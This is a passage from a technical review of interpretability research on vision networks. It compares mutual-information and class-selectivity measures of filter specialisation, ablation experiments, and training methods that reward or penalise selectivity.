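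With VGG-11 on STL-10, PICNN lowered the MIS by 8%. By the MIS alone, it made the filters slightly less class-specific. But the PICNN network lost 40 points when each class's group of filters was removed, compared with half a point for the standard network, so PICNN had made the network depend heavily on those groups. The weak baseline explains some of this difference, but a loss of 40 points is still large.

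DenseNet-121 on the PASCAL animals shows the opposite. PICNN raised the MIS by 55%, but removing the group lowered accuracy by 15.4 points, less than the 20.4 points in the standard network. Guo and colleagues suggest that PICNN works poorly with DenseNet because each layer connects to all earlier ones, which brings too many simple features into the target layer. The figures suggest instead that the standard DenseNet is the unusual case. PICNN lost even less accuracy with MobileNetV2 (8.4 points) and EfficientNet-B0 (6.7 points) on the same images. Removing random groups lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points in the other 23 standard networks, but by more in the standard DenseNet. Its random groups alone reached 0.917, against 0.918 for the full network, so they may have contained most of the layer.

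Among PICNN networks with different architectures, a higher MIS also failed to identify those that depended most on their class groups. On the PASCAL animals, EfficientNet-B0 had the highest MIS of the six architectures in the main comparison, at 0.253, and lost the least accuracy without its class group. VGG-11 had the lowest MIS, at 0.166, and lost the most accuracy, 49.4 points. The rank correlation between MIS and loss of accuracy is −0.94 on the PASCAL animals, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. These are not three independent results, because they use the same six architectures, which also differ in many other ways. Redundancy among informative filters may partly explain the negative correlation.

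### The scores as shares of the ceiling

Guo and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The networks seem more specialised when their very small raw scores are divided by the ceiling. For comparison, the last column gives the number of classes for which a noiseless on/off filter would have to be on to get the same score.

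| Dataset | Network | MIS (nats) | Ceiling (nats) | Share of ceiling | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.191 | 0.325 | 59% | about 2 |
| | PICNN | 0.243 | 0.325 | 75% | between 1 and 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 0.020 | 0.056 | 36% | about 14 |
| | PICNN | 0.026 | 0.056 | 46% | about 8 |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 0.010 | 0.031 | 32% | about 27 |
| | PICNN | 0.017 | 0.031 | 54% | about 7 |

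PICNN's raw gain was 0.052 nats on CIFAR-10 and 0.007 on TinyImageNet. But as a share of the ceiling, the gain was larger on TinyImageNet (22 percentage points) than on CIFAR-10 (16 percentage points).

The figures are less certain for datasets with many classes. Guo and colleagues report values to three decimal places, and rounding alone could shift a TinyImageNet share by 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Estimation noise also matters more when there are many classes. If each entry had a random error of 0.001 nats, the largest of 200 estimates for an uninformative filter would average about 0.0027 nats, or 9% of the ceiling. The same noise would hardly affect the CIFAR-10 figures.

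The raw TinyImageNet scores are also further evidence that the 2020 ImageNet figures, both above 0.5, are on a different scale.

On the larger datasets, the higher MIS came with lower ordinary accuracy, which fell from 0.755 to 0.724 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.619 to 0.555 on TinyImageNet. Guo and colleagues' overall claim that PICNN keeps comparable accuracy fits their smaller datasets better than these two. The gate had also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, so both methods lost accuracy when the filters had to be divided among many classes.

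### Related measures in 2025 and 2026

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that report the MIS are hard to find. The abbreviation does not reliably identify them, because other researchers use it for something else. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), for example, uses "MIS" for the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, a different measure, and compares neurons across vision models and the macaque visual cortex with it.

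*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) contains the closest equivalent to the mutual information matrix. It studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and reports the mutual information between each neuron's activity (spike or no spike) and every one-vs-rest label. Neurons with more information about the class also tended to have a higher degree of connectivity, most clearly between the last pair of layers. A neuron with a high value in the matrix is therefore not necessarily an isolated specialist, although neurons could still connect mostly within groups.

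*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) supports sorting filters by their best class, as the MIS does when it keeps the largest entry in each row. The paper describes attempts to change a network's answer by amplifying the filters for a target class. One filter had a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so amplifying it to get the answer "cat" could make "dog" more likely. Restricting the choice to filters whose best class was the target raised the success rate from 58.9% to 76.3%. The ranking used selectivity rather than mutual information, but the largest entry in each row of a mutual information matrix could also identify a filter's best class.

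*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) applies mutual information to whole modules. It uses the mutual information between an image's class and the module that the network selects for it, together with the effective number of modules in use. A low effective number reveals collapse, in which a few modules handle all the images. The mutual information would also be zero if one module handled every image. The MIS has no such check for a plane-only layer.

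Two recent ablation designs avoid weaknesses in the comparison between standard and PICNN networks. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) compares class-specific neurons with randomly chosen ones in the same audio network, so the random group serves as a control. In a music task, switching off 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz affected the targeted classes more clearly than switching off random neurons did. In an emotional speech task, switching off the targeted neurons reduced accuracy for anger and happiness, while accuracy for the other classes changed little.

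The second design puts that comparison between classes into a single number. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on language models divided into modules, pairs a mutual information measure with a "selective lesion score". The score is high if disabling a module harms one field of knowledge more than the others. In an image classifier, it would compare the loss of accuracy on planes with the loss on the other nine classes after removing the plane filters. The score would be high if accuracy on planes fell from 95% to 10% while the other classes stayed at 95%, but zero if every class fell to 10%. Accuracy without the group, as Guo and colleagues measure it, could be 10% in both cases.

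## Whether informative units matter more to the network

A filter can carry a lot of information about a class without the network needing it, like the plane filter whose output the classifier ignores. Such cases may be rare, though. If networks usually depended more on their informative units than on the others, a high MIS would at least show that the units doing most of the work are specialised. ("Unit" here covers both the filters of a convolutional layer and the neurons of a fully connected one.)

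In 2018, two groups used ablation to test whether informative units matter more to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, claimed that specialised units matter no more than others and may even be harmful. Amjad and colleagues replied that the answer changes when one compares units within a layer instead of across the whole network. Both groups tested small fully connected networks, and Morcos and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with up to 50 layers. Neither group tested vision transformers.

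### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues first asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise the training set. They trained networks on partly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, and found that these networks lost accuracy faster as units were switched off. They also trained 200 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the five that did best on new images withstood this ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that did well on new images therefore seemed to rely less on single units. Morcos and colleagues then asked whether units that specialise in one class are an exception.

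They measured specialisation with the class selectivity index, which they adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 2.0 for planes and 0.5 for everything else has an index of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The index is 0 if the mean is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

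Morcos and colleagues computed the index in a fully connected network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how this changed the loss on test images.

On MNIST, the rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, so the two were almost unrelated. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. On ImageNet, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

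In an appendix, Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information instead of the index. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of damage, though the results were "a little less consistent", with some sign of a relation in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. They concluded that focusing on the most selective units may mislead researchers who are trying to understand a network.

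The test disadvantages specialised units because it averages the damage over all classes. By this measure, a filter that helps a little with every class can matter more than one that is essential only for recognising planes. Removing one unit at a time also hides the importance of any unit that has duplicates.

### Batch normalisation and the choice of measure

Morcos and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without batch normalisation, which re-centres and rescales each unit's values over each batch of training images. The networks trained with it had much lower class selectivity, but their filters had higher mutual information with the class.

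The mutual information here is about the full label, so it rewards filters that divide the classes evenly. The selectivity index rewards filters that respond to few classes. For a noiseless on/off filter that is on for s of C equally common classes, the index is

(C − s) / (C + s − 2)

With ten classes, the three measures compare as follows:

| Classes for which the filter is on | Selectivity index | Information about the full label (nats) | Largest one-vs-rest information (nats) |
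|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.611 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

If batch normalisation turned one-class filters into three-class filters, selectivity would fall from 1.00 to 0.64 and information about the full label would rise from 0.325 to 0.611 nats. Morcos and colleagues interpret their result as such a shift, from filters with concentrated class information to filters with information about several classes.

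The last column is the quantity that the MIS averages, and it matches neither of the others. It falls along with the selectivity index in the first four rows, but in the last row it is at its maximum while the index is close to zero, because that filter's mean activation is nearly the same for its best class as for the other classes. The index also depends on the baseline of the activations. Adding 1 to every activation of the one-class filter lowers its index from 1.00 to 0.33 but leaves its mutual information unchanged.

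The batch normalisation result therefore doesn't show which way the MIS would have moved. One-vs-rest information falls from 0.325 to 0.134 nats in the change from one class to three. But suppose a filter first responds to one plane in ten and nothing else, then to every plane and every ship. As in the experiment, its selectivity falls (from 1.00 to 0.80) and its information about the full label rises (from 0.023 to 0.500 nats). Its one-vs-rest information also rises, from 0.023 to 0.186 nats. The networks without batch normalisation also contained dead filters, which never activate. Fewer dead filters would raise the average of any information measure, including the MIS.

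### Three measures and cumulative ablation

Amjad and colleagues tested three information measures on fully connected networks. They first reduced each neuron's output to one bit, called T here, which for most of their networks records whether the neuron is on or off. The first two measures are the entropy of T and its mutual information with the full class label Y. The third is Kullback-Leibler selectivity:

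max over y of Σ p(t|y) ln [p(t|y) / p(t)]

where the sum, which runs over the two values of T, is the divergence for class y. Entropy shows only whether the neuron's output varies. A neuron that is on for a random half of the images has the maximum entropy of 0.693 nats and no information about the class. Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the measure that earlier ranked the plane filter (2.303) above the five-class filter (0.693).

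In an appendix, Amjad and colleagues also define "labeled mutual information", the largest information that a neuron carries about any one-vs-rest label. This is the quantity that the MIS averages over a layer. They show how it relates to Kullback-Leibler selectivity:

I(T; 1[Y = y]) = p(y) D_y + (1 − p(y)) D_not-y

D_y is the divergence for class y, and D_not-y is the same divergence for all the other classes together. For the plane filter, this gives 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325 nats. The one-vs-rest information weights D_y by the frequency of the class, so it shrinks as the number of classes grows, while Kullback-Leibler selectivity has no such weight. The ablation experiments cover only entropy, mutual information with the full label and Kullback-Leibler selectivity, so they provide only indirect evidence about the MIS.

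The networks for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The CIFAR-10 networks had four, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. Amjad and colleagues trained versions with different activation functions and different methods of reducing overfitting, and averaged each result over 50 networks, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

They ranked the neurons by each measure and removed them cumulatively, once from lowest to highest and once from highest to lowest. As a control, they also removed neurons in random order. If a measure indicates importance, removing neurons with low values should do less damage than random removal, and removing neurons with high values should do more.

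When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together by mutual information, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was small for networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) but large for networks trained with dropout. Removing neurons with low Kullback-Leibler selectivity did slightly less damage than random removal, but this advantage did not appear on FashionMNIST.

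Ranking neurons within one layer at a time gave different results for networks with ReLU neurons. In the first hidden layer of a FashionMNIST network, removing neurons with low values on any of the measures did less damage than removing random ones, and removing neurons with high values did more. In the second layer, removing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons, half the layer, had almost no effect. Removing the neurons with the highest mutual information or Kullback-Leibler selectivity did the most damage. The exception was that removing neurons with low Kullback-Leibler selectivity from the second layer did more damage than removing random ones.

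The within-layer relation was weak for sigmoid neurons, whose outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and unclear for networks with batch normalisation. Neurons in the batch-normalised networks tended to score higher on the measures, but removing them in order of score had little effect. Amjad and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation combined with dropout may make neurons more redundant. This matters for the MIS because Liang and colleagues used ResNets, which normally include batch normalisation.

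In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, the final version of the study, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) add that the ablation curves can suggest how neurons work together. If random and ranked removal do similar damage in a layer of individually informative neurons, the neurons are probably redundant, which seemed to be the case in the second layer of the MNIST network. If the neurons vary a lot but are individually uninformative, synergy is the more likely explanation, as in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. The method needs only one value per neuron, so it takes far less computation than a partial information decomposition, but it produces hypotheses about redundancy and synergy rather than measurements of them.

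### Simpson's paradox across layers

A relation that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Here is an invented network with three neurons in each of two layers:

| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information (nats) | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 0.04 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 0.06 | 14 |
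| D | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.22 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0.24 | 3 |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron is always the more important one, so the rank correlation is 1, but across all six neurons it is −0.54. If the losses from removing each neuron add up, the network would lose 36 points without its three least informative neurons and 6 without its three most informative, compared with an average of 21 for three neurons chosen at random.

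Amjad and colleagues explain their reversal by noting that the second layer needs the general features from the first, although second-layer neurons are individually more informative and more redundant. In the MNIST networks with dropout, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any second-layer neuron. Removing the least informative neurons first across the whole network therefore eliminated almost all of the first layer before any of the second, and accuracy collapsed.

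Amjad and colleagues say the paradox resolves their apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues, but it can explain only part of the conflict. Morcos and colleagues also calculated correlations separately for each layer, and selectivity was still negatively correlated with damage in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Other differences between the studies may account for the rest. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation in such networks either. Morcos and colleagues also removed units individually when they compared selectivity with importance, whereas Amjad and colleagues removed them cumulatively, which reveals the importance of units that have duplicates.

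In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos and colleagues (2023) studied a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. They removed filters cumulatively from one of its four modules at a time. Removing the most selective filters did less damage than removing random ones in the first three modules, but more in the last. They expected the last module to differ because its filters supply the class information for the network's decision.

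The importance of selective filters also changed during training. Average selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. Removing selective filters from the first and third modules did the most damage in those early epochs, although removing random filters did even more. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective filters in the earlier modules of a trained network are mostly left over from this period.

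The MIS usually describes the last convolutional layer, so the result for the last module is the most relevant. It suggests that specialised filters there matter more than average, at least as a group and when specialisation is defined as a high selectivity index.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can hide severe damage to a few classes, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy for each class separately after removing a unit, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used ResNet-18 and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

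One filter in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing that filter alone lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point.

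The largest drop in accuracy among many classes is partly due to chance, just as the largest of many noisy information estimates is too high. Suppose removing an irrelevant filter makes 2% of images, chosen at random, go from right to wrong and another 2% go from wrong to right. With the 200 test images per class that Zhou and colleagues used for Places, the largest drop among 365 classes would average about 4 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, it would average about 9. Drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to be due to chance, but a drop of 10 points on ImageNet would be weak evidence that a filter matters to a class.

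Zhou and colleagues ran a control that addresses much of this problem. They mixed a layer's units by a random rotation, removed one of the resulting directions, and undid the rotation. Each direction is a weighted combination of many units, and its largest drop for a single class has the same upward bias as a unit's. Removing units still caused larger single-class drops than removing random directions, so the network's class-specific information tends to align with individual units.

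Zhou and colleagues agree with Morcos and colleagues that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. For the worst-affected class, removing more selective units did more damage, a relation Zhou and colleagues describe as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, are more cautious about the same relation. They report a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude, and note that some highly selective units were critical for a class while many were unimportant. Both groups name the summed absolute size of a unit's weights as a useful predictor of its importance, and this sum is calculated without the class labels.

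Selectivity also helps to predict which class a unit matters to. Zhou and colleagues used each unit's selectivity values for all 365 classes to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. They fitted the prediction on three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Because the prediction used all of a unit's values rather than only the largest, the result supports keeping the full row of the mutual information matrix, but this still needs to be tested with mutual information.

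Removing groups of units had larger effects. Zhou and colleagues ranked units in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet by how much removing them reduced accuracy for a class. Removing the top five lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect. A class can therefore depend on a few units, but this is not evidence that informative units matter more, because the units were selected by their effect on accuracy rather than by how informative they were. Amjad and colleagues cite a similar result for VGG-16, another convolutional network, in which removing four of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

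### Disagreement between selectivity measures

The choice of specialisation measure matters as much as the choice of damage measure. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several specialisation measures on more than 5,000 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using about 720,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. The measures included the class selectivity index, under another name, and precision, which is the share of a unit's 60 most strongly activating images that belong to one class.

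The two measures gave very different results for the last hidden layer. Of its 2,239 units, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 when the test used the top 100 images.

Even units that scored highly on both measures were poor detectors. One had an index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed Monarch butterflies. But these were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, but nearly all the images above that threshold showed something else.

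Such a high share of false alarms is partly due to the number of classes. Suppose a filter is on for 90% of the images in one class and 8% of all other images, with a thousand equally common classes. About 99% of the images that turn it on are false alarms because the other classes are so numerous. Its selectivity index is still 0.84. Its one-vs-rest information is 0.0020 nats, or 25% of the ceiling, which reflects both the good hit rate and the many false alarms.

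The index is also hard to compare between datasets. An on/off filter that responds to five classes has an index of 0.38 if the dataset has ten classes and 0.99 if it has a thousand. The average in AlexNet's last hidden layer was 0.848, which a noiseless on/off unit would score if it were on for about 83 of the 1,000 classes. This fits another of Gale and colleagues' findings, that units had almost the same index for their second-best class as for their best. The averages in that layer were 0.831 for the second-best class and 0.848 for the best, and one unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

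Gale and colleagues constructed cases to show how the index can mislead, with ten classes of 100 images each. The one-vs-rest information for these cases follows from their description:

| Unit's behaviour | Selectivity index | One-vs-rest information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| On for one image of one class, off for all others | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| On for every image of one class, off for all others | 1.00 | 0.325 |
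| High for all images, but slightly higher for every image of one class | 0.06 | 0.325 |

Mutual information distinguishes the unit that detects one image from the unit that detects a whole class, and it gives a perfect score to the third unit, which separates its class perfectly. The index does neither. The drawback of mutual information is that the third unit gets a perfect score even though it is not active only for its class.

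Across AlexNet's units, the selectivity index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and only 0.14 with maximum informedness. Maximum informedness is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate at the best threshold. It is probably the closest measure in the comparison to one-vs-rest information, since both depend on how well an activation separates one class from the rest and neither changes when the activations are rescaled. Because the correlation is low, ablation results for the selectivity index may not hold for the MIS, including the encouraging result for the last module of ResNet-50.

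Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. They acknowledge that the conclusion depends partly on how strictly one defines "detector", and that a unit can respond to a feature that is more common in one class. Removing such a unit could still reduce the network's accuracy on that class, as Zhou and colleagues found.

### Averaging over units and layers

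An average across layers depends on how many units each layer has. Suppose two layers of 64 filters have average scores of 0.05 and 0.15 nats, so the average over all filters is 0.10. If the second layer had 128 filters with the same average, the network average would rise to 0.117 even though neither layer had become more specialised. Computing a separate MIS for each layer avoids this problem, and also avoids comparing early, general filters with late, redundant ones.

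Averaging within a layer has a similar weakness when some units are inactive. Amjad and colleagues counted about 70 active neurons out of 250 in the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing the other 180 made almost no difference. Inactive neurons carry no information, so leaving them out would multiply both the layer's average mutual information and the MIS by about 3.6 without changing what the network can do.

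The fourth hidden layer shows that counting only active units isn't enough either. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of its 500 neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, before the network could no longer classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. The average gives all 250 equal weight, although 150 of them weren't needed.

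## Networks trained to have more or less selective units

The ablation experiments described so far remove units from a network that has already learned to rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, object that such experiments show which units a trained network uses, but not whether it needed to learn selective ones. A network that loses its only plane filter may no longer recognise planes, but with different training it might have recognised them just as well from a combination of unselective filters, as the binary layer does. Duplicate filters cause the opposite error, because removing one can have little effect while its copy remains, which is why Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively.

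Leavitt and Morcos therefore rewarded or penalised selectivity during training instead of altering a trained network. They then compared the accuracy of the resulting networks.

### The selectivity term

They used the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's mean activation for its best class with its mean for all the others, and added it to the training loss:

loss = CE − α × (mean selectivity index)

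CE is the ordinary classification loss. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and the size of α sets the strength. With α = −1, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the total loss by 0.13, the same as a fall of 0.13 in the classification loss. Averaging the index over the units in each layer, and then over the layers, stops the wide later layers from dominating the mean. The term covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify.

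One reason for choosing this index was that gradient descent can optimise it. The nearest-neighbour estimate behind the MIS would not work in the same way, because it depends on counts of neighbouring images, which a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't alter.

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each value of α, whereas Liang and colleagues published a single figure for each of their networks.

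### Accuracy at each level of selectivity

Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm:

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 0.35 (standard) | 51.57% |
| | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| | 0.12 | no significant difference from standard |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 (standard) | baseline |
| | about 0.09 | no loss |
| | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
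| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 (standard) | baseline |
| | about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

On TinyImageNet, every penalty from α = −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy, and −1 improved it most. Accuracy fell below the standard level only when the mean index dropped under about 0.10. Many kinds of penalty reduce overfitting, and Leavitt and Morcos do not report a comparison with an unrelated penalty of similar strength, so the improvement doesn't prove that selectivity had been lowering the network's accuracy.

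A loss of 2 points on CIFAR-10 would also mean about a quarter more mistakes, since the standard ResNet20 that Liang and colleagues trained got about 8% of the test images wrong. Still, a network whose units have almost no selectivity by this index can classify nearly as well as a standard one.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5, and ResNet20's fell by 5 points at α = 0.7. Leavitt and Morcos tested two explanations for the drop other than selectivity itself. The reward produced many dead units in ResNet20, but accuracy still collapsed when a different activation function eliminated them. A unit can also get a high index by responding to very few images, but at α = 0.7 most units in ResNet20 still responded to over 80% of images.

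They conclude that selectivity in single units is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for accurate classification. This conclusion is about the index, which can be low even when class information remains.

### Selectivity hidden in combinations or other layers

A network can lower its mean index by spreading selectivity over combinations of units. For example, suppose a plane filter P and a ship filter S each have an activation of 1 for their own class and 0 for the other nine. The network could replace them with two filters that compute P + S and 1 + P − S. The first gives 1 for planes and ships and 0 for everything else. The second gives 2 for planes, 0 for ships and 1 for everything else. The mean index falls from 1.00 to 0.59, yet the next layer can recover both original filters by adding and subtracting. The average of the two filters' best one-vs-rest information falls less, from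 0.325 to 0.256 nats, because the second filter still identifies planes perfectly.

To test whether the penalty had hidden selectivity by mixing the units, Leavitt and Morcos first compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had only mixed the units, penalised networks would have differed from standard ones no more than they differed from each other. Penalised networks differed more from standard ones for every penalty on CIFAR-10 and for all but the weakest on TinyImageNet. The penalty therefore did more than mix the units, but this comparison does not show that the extra change was a loss of selectivity.

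The second check tested that directly by finding, for each layer, the rotation of its activations that gave the highest mean index. Averaged over the network, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed some selectivity altogether. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was about the same for every α. Class selectivity there seems to have remained, either in combinations of units or masked by a raised baseline, which the procedure removes by subtracting each direction's lowest value before computing the index. The MIS usually describes the last convolutional layer, which is one of the two where a low index is least informative.

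Selectivity could also move from one layer to another. This was unlikely in the main experiments, because only the output layer was exempt. Leavitt and Morcos also applied the term to just the first three or the last three layers. Penalising the first three still improved accuracy on TinyImageNet and had little or no effect on CIFAR-10. Penalising the last three lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and improved it on TinyImageNet by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak. Selectivity therefore seems more useful in late layers than in early ones, which agrees with the ablation results for the last module of ResNet-50.

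### Whether the results conflict with the gate

Liang and colleagues claimed that class-specific filters do not reduce accuracy, but Leavitt and Morcos found that even a slight push towards selectivity does. Both groups trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, so the architecture and the dataset cannot explain the difference.

The gate acts on the last convolutional layer, whereas the selectivity term also acts on early layers, whose edge and texture detectors need to serve many classes. This difference can be only part of the explanation, because rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers also lowered accuracy immediately in both networks tested.

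The training objective probably matters more. The selectivity term pushes every unit towards an index of 1, whether or not this helps classification. With ten classes, a filter that usefully responds to both planes and ships has an index of 0.80, and the term keeps pushing it to drop one of them. The term also ignores which class a unit responds to most, so a layer that detects only planes would satisfy it completely, and the classification loss has to counteract this. The gate is trained with a classification loss, which measures how well the filters assigned to a class can recognise that class. The pressure to specialise eases once they recognise it well enough, so filters may still respond weakly to other classes if the classifier can still tell the classes apart.

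The strengths of the two methods are difficult to compare. One group reports strength as α, the other as one gated epoch in three, and neither measured its networks with the other's score. The gated network reached only 49% of the MIS ceiling on CIFAR-10, so gating may have been a milder intervention than the training method suggests.

The measurements are compatible, but the general claims conflict because both go beyond the evidence. Class-specific filters can reduce accuracy, as Liang and colleagues found on ImageNet and Guo and colleagues later found on some datasets with both the gate and PICNN. Penalising or rewarding one index cannot show that every kind of specialisation is harmful.

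### Selectivity in the first epoch

Ranadive and colleagues used the same kind of term to find out when selectivity matters during training. They applied a very strong penalty, α = −20, to the first three of ResNet-50's four modules on ImageNet. Networks penalised from the start learned significantly worse than standard ones. Accuracy was close to normal when the same penalty began one to five epochs later, so the strength of the penalty alone cannot explain the harm.

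The damage was reversible when the penalty lasted only four epochs, and the network had caught up by epoch 20. It had not caught up after 60 epochs when the penalty was left on from the start. A mild penalty of −1 made little difference even when applied from the start, which is compatible with the 2020 results.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that an untrained network behaves almost like a linear one, so later layers can pass on crude class detectors formed in earlier layers. In support, they found that early and late layers had much more similar representations in the first few epochs than afterwards. But rewarding extra selectivity during the first epoch, or the first four, did not speed up learning and made the networks worse.

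Most of these runs stopped at epoch 20 of the 90 used for full training, so they are weaker evidence that late suppression doesn't harm final accuracy. The penalty also excluded the last module. The experiments therefore show that early layers can lose much of their selectivity after the first epoch without harm, but they don't show this for the layer on which the MIS is usually measured.

### Corrupted and adversarial images

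Accuracy on clean images is only one measure of whether selectivity is useful. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) took networks trained with the selectivity term and tested them on images with ordinary corruptions, such as a camera or bad weather might cause, and on adversarial images.

Less selective networks were more robust to image corruption. On corrupted TinyImageNet images, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2, and it improved for all 15 types of corruption. The result was similar after allowing for differences in accuracy on clean images. More selective networks, however, were more robust to adversarial images. This agrees with the 2020 finding that the gated network was much harder to attack than the standard one, although the gate and the selectivity term reward different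 things.

Training for robustness can also change selectivity. Training on adversarial images raised the networks' mean selectivity, and a training method meant to protect against corruption lowered it. Two networks can therefore differ in selectivity because of their training images, even if neither was deliberately trained to have specialised units. This could also affect comparisons of MIS values, so the networks should share a training procedure as well as a dataset.

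### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, describes the question of whether to encourage specialised units as unsettled. It cites one study in which reducing the number of single-meaning neurons improved performance, and another in which such neurons were more common in more capable models.

Some recent training methods target another property and measure selectivity afterwards. *NM-Hebb* (2025) combines a local learning rule, modelled on how connections between brain cells strengthen, with a loss that groups similar images together. The paper reports filter selectivity and the number of texture-detecting filters alongside accuracy.

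Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged the units of a vision transformer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. They trained three networks at each penalty strength on 100 ImageNet classes. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units that the class activated most, recorded those units' activations on an image of the class, substituted them while the network processed another image, and measured how much the output changed. The effect was 1.68 times that of 16 random units in standard networks and 2.79 times in networks trained with the strongest penalty. Average selectivity per neuron, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

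If the result holds, a group of units can become more influential while an average over single units, such as the MIS, stays the same. But the evidence is weak. The very low p-value comes from a test that assumes 60 combinations of class and training run are independent, and a test on the averages of the three runs gave p = 0.082. The 16 units were also only 6.1% closer together on the grid than in standard networks, so "cluster" overstates how closely they are grouped.

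*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in a model with a similar spatial layout impaired face recognition, and concludes that the face regions are necessary for face perception. By the 2020 argument, this result shows that the trained model uses those units, but not whether a model trained without them would recognise faces less well.

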